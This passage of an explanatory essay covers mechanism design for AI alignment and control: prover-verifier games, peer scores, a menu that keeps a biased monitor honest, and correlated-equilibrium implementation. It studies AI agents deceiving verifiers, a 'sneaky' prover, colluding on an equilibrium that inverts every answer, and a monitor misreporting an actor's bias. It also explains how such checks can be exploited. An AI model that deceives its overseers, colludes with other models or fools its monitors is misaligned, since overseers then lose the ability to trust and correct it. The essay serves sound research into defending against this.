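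The bad equilibria disappear when the verifier commits to its strategy first. If it commits to accepting only when it finds a plus sign at the coordinates, the prover's best reply is to send correct coordinates whenever it can. This gives the verifier a perfect score, so it cannot score less in any equilibrium. Changing the order of moves therefore makes every equilibrium complete and sound, without changing either model's reward.

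Anil and colleagues tested the idea on two small algorithmic tasks. Verifiers trained against self-interested provers learned sensible checks, which held up even when the researchers froze the verifier and optimised messages to fool it. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

The guarantee relies on Anil and colleagues' assumptions that the verifier has some perfect check available and that each side can use only a restricted set of strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove that when these restrictions are relaxed, a verifier-first equilibrium need not be a valid protocol, nor a valid protocol an equilibrium.

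A verifier that maximises its average accuracy may leave a gap that a prover can always exploit. Suppose one check accepts any false claim with a probability of 10%, while another always rejects 99% of false claims and always accepts the remaining 1%. The second check makes fewer mistakes on average, so the verifier chooses it, even though some false claims then succeed every time. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also consider training a verifier to minimise its worst-case error. They tested several protocols on a code-checking task with language models.

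*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies the game to language models with two kinds of prover, one helpful and one sneaky. It proves that a verifier-first equilibrium is again necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol, under assumptions that include deterministic provers. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to attack during training. These results are encouraging, but the theorem concerns exact equilibria, which training may not reach.

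### A recent theory that asks for one good equilibrium

In September 2026, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris published *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a general theory of incentives for AI systems whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. They assume that a system can hide its abilities by doing badly on tests but can't fake abilities it lacks. They aim mainly for partial implementation. They note that full implementation could deter collusion between agents, but leave it to future work. The paper contains proofs and stylised examples but no experiments.

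One of the examples uses peer scores to control what two agents do. The story here is an illustration, but the numbers come from the original example. A project is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it is sound, both agents see a high signal. If it is unsound, one agent sees a high signal and the other a low one, with each equally likely to see the low one. The designer wants both agents to go ahead if the project is sound and both to hold back if it isn't, but each agent would rather go ahead in either case.

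The agents report their signals. If both report "high", the designer tells them to go ahead, and otherwise she tells them to hold back. Her rewards forbid any other action and cancel out whatever an agent gains from going ahead. The only thing left for an agent to care about is a peer score, which depends on both reports:

| | Other agent reports "high" | Other agent reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
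| Agent reports "high" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports "low" | 1 | −1 |

These scores come from a quadratic rule that rewards accurate probabilities. An agent with a high signal thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other also has one. An agent with a low signal is certain that the other has a high one. The rule treats each report as a forecast and scores it against what the other agent reports, as

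2 × (probability given to the other's report) − (sum of the squared probabilities).

For a "high" report that meets another "high" report, this is 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9.

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a high signal expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from reporting "low". An agent with a low signal expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from reporting "high". Honesty yields 2/9 more than lying in both cases, and the designer always gets what she wants.

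The same scores also support an equilibrium in which one agent always reports "high" and the other always reports "low", whatever they see. Against an agent that always reports "high", a "low" report earns 1 and a "high" report earns 7/9. Against an agent that always reports "low", a "high" report earns 1/9 and a "low" report earns −1. Each agent would earn less by deviating alone, so this equilibrium is strict. In it, the agents hold back every time, which is right only when the project is unsound, so the designer's success rate falls from 100% to 50%.

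Two agents who could plan jointly would probably not choose this outcome. If both report honestly, each earns 2/3 on average. Here one earns 1 and the other 1/9, so even if they took turns in the two roles, each would average only 5/9. But agents that adjust separately could get stuck in this outcome, and the one that always reports "low" would have no incentive to change.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a much more general version of the honest equilibrium. If agents with different types always hold different beliefs about the others, and they can choose any report, then for any rule the agents are able to carry out, some peer score supports it as an equilibrium. The designer multiplies the score by a number large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying. This assumes that rewards are free and unlimited, and that the designer knows what each type believes. Qiu and colleagues'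 method requires less knowledge, because their expert estimates how one answer relates to another. Multiplying the scores doesn't remove the bad equilibrium in the example, because it also magnifies the loss from leaving that equilibrium.

### Opposed biases and a single equilibrium

Another of their examples does leave only one equilibrium. Two agents observe a number θ, and the designer wants each agent to choose an action equal to θ. Agent i has a bias bᵢ and would rather choose θ + bᵢ. The designer doesn't know the biases, but she knows that they have opposite signs and knows the curve that relates them.

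In the simplest case, the biases are equal and opposite, such as −1 and 1. Without a penalty, the agents choose θ − 1 and θ + 1. The reward formula lets the designer penalise both agents by 4.5 times the square of the difference between their actions, and they then choose θ − 0.1 and θ + 0.1. Agreeing on some other number isn't an equilibrium. If both chose θ + 1, for instance, the agent with a bias of −1 would gain by moving down. The designer can bring both actions as close to θ as desired by increasing the penalty.

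The result depends heavily on the known relation between the biases. If both agents had a bias of 1, each would choose θ + 1, and a penalty for disagreement would not change their choices. Models with similar training could well share a bias, so a designer would need evidence that their models' biases are opposed.

### A menu for a biased monitor

In their last example, a weak monitor has to correct a strong actor. The right action θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The actor sees θ but prefers θ + b, and its loss is the squared distance between the action taken and θ + b. The monitor can't see θ, but it can see the actor's bias b, perhaps by reading the actor's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias w and prefers θ + w. The designer doesn't know θ or b, and knows only that w lies within certain limits.

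If the monitor could choose any reward for the actor, it would make the actor choose θ + w and so replace the actor's bias with its own. The designer therefore offers the monitor a limited menu. Each item corresponds to a claim b̂ about the actor's bias and gives the actor a reward of −2b̂a for any action a between 0 and 1. This shifts the actor's preferred action from θ + b to θ + b − b̂, so a true claim cancels the bias.

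With only these rewards on the menu, the monitor would still misreport the actor's bias. If b = 0.3 and w = 0.1, it would report a bias of 0.2, and the actor would choose θ + 0.1, the monitor's preferred action. To prevent this, every item on the menu also permits two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one far below 0 (1.8 and −0.8 in one of the paper's illustrations). The designer sets the rewards for these actions so that the actor takes the high one exactly when its shifted preference is above 1, and the low one exactly when that preference is below 0.

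After a true claim, the shifted preference is θ, which always lies between 0 and 1, so the actor chooses θ. After the false claim of 0.2, the shifted preference is θ + 0.1, and the actor jumps to 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's loss is the squared distance between the actor's choice and the action the monitor prefers, and it averages 0.01 if the monitor tells the truth. The lie reduces the loss to zero for 90% of the values of θ, but the jumps raise the average to about 0.056. Even claiming 0.29 instead of 0.3 raises the average loss from 0.01 to about 0.013.

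Bergemann and colleagues prove that telling the truth is the monitor's only best choice for every bias within the limits, as long as the extreme actions are far enough away. The actor's best choice is also unique, except when θ is exactly 0 or 1, where it is indifferent between the right action and an extreme one. These values have probability zero, so any other equilibrium leads to the same outcome with probability one. Although the paper's general requirement is only partial implementation, this menu comes close to guaranteeing full implementation.

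The guarantee holds only if both models behave precisely. Near the ends of the range, the actor gains little by choosing the right action. At θ = 0.99 the extreme action is worse for it by only 0.016, so an actor whose training stopped slightly short of the optimum might choose 1.8. A monitor that reports honestly but underestimates the bias by 0.02 would cause a jump in 2% of cases. The average loss to the designer would be small, about 0.013 compared with 0.09 for an uncorrected actor. But as with Solomon's fines, the threat works only if she is willing to carry it out, which here means permitting actions far outside the range she wants.

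### Models that learn by playing

Which equilibrium two models reach in training can depend on where they start. In the yes-or-no example, each model's score is 0.18 × d₁ × d₂. Suppose each model adjusts its own d by gradient ascent on its score, and both use the same learning rate. Each model's d then changes in proportion to the other's, so the sum of the two moves away from zero while the difference between them shrinks. If the sum is positive at the start, both models become honest, and if it is negative, both learn to invert their answers. For example, if a mostly honest model with d = 0.1 is trained with a partner with d = −0.3, both end up inverting every answer.

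This is reassuring for models that start out honest. Qiu and colleagues found that peer-score training had little effect on Llama models that nobody had trained to deceive. But a designer who relies on the starting point has to know whether her models start out honest, and she may be using peer scores because she can't tell honest answers from dishonest ones. She doesn't need to know where the models start if every point where learning can settle gives the outcome she wants.

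*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) provides such a guarantee for a large class of goals. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. If someone draws a combination from it and privately tells each participant their own part, no participant can gain by doing something else. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's game with a fast and a slow provider, a coin toss could decide which agent uses the fast provider and which uses the slow one. An agent told to use the fast provider gets 6 and would get 2 by switching, while one told to use the slow provider gets 4 and would get 3 by switching. The coin toss is therefore a correlated equilibrium, although neither agent tosses a coin as part of its own strategy.

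Correlated equilibria matter because agents can reach them with simple learning rules, such as regret matching. After each round, an agent calculates how much more reward it would have received so far if it had played a different action every time it played its latest one. The larger this regret, the more likely the agent is to switch to that other action in the next round. It doesn't need to know the others' reward functions or calculate an equilibrium. In 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that if all agents learn this way, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

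Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so requiring all correlated equilibria to be good is stricter than Maskin's requirement, which covers only Nash equilibria. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement places no further restriction on the designer's goal. When there are two or more participants, lotteries and payments are available, and the goal selects one outcome in each state, a mechanism can achieve the goal in every correlated equilibrium if and only if the goal is Maskin monotonic.

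Their mechanism asks each participant to report the state twice. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The designer picks one participant at random and looks at the second report, which determines the outcome unless someone challenges it.
2. Another participant's first report counts as a challenge if it shows a preference for an alternative that this participant would not want if the second report were true. The designer then usually supplies that alternative, as Maskin's mechanism does for a whistle-blower.
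3. With a small probability, a challenge instead leads to a lottery that gives participants a reason to state their own preferences truthfully.
4. A participant whose second report draws a challenge pays a fine larger than anything a different outcome could be worth to him.

Monotonicity ensures that someone can challenge any false report that would lead to a wrong outcome, and the fine makes such reports unprofitable. The hardest case in the proof is a participant whose own two reports conflict, so that he in effect challenges himself. Additional fines, based on what the others report about him, rule this out. In equilibrium nobody challenges anyone and nobody pays a fine. The mechanism is finite and uses no integer game, so learners don't keep choosing ever larger numbers.

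Banerjee and colleagues tested it in a simulation of trade between a buyer and a seller who used regret matching. The simulated traders converged to the desired outcomes without knowing each other's preferences. These traders were simple algorithms, so the result does not establish how language models would behave. Developers generally train large neural networks with methods that have not been proven to minimise regret. Learners also find out about the fines by incurring them, so early rounds can produce wrong outcomes and large penalties even if later rounds do not.

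The theorem also assumes that the participants know the state and that their preferences change with it in the way monotonicity requires. The two models that answer yes-or-no questions don't meet the second condition, because their preferences would be the same whichever answer was right, even if both always observed it. No mechanism that relies on their reports alone could therefore rule out the inverted equilibrium. A designer who wants the full guarantee has to make at least one model's preferences depend on the right answer, for example by checking some of the answers.
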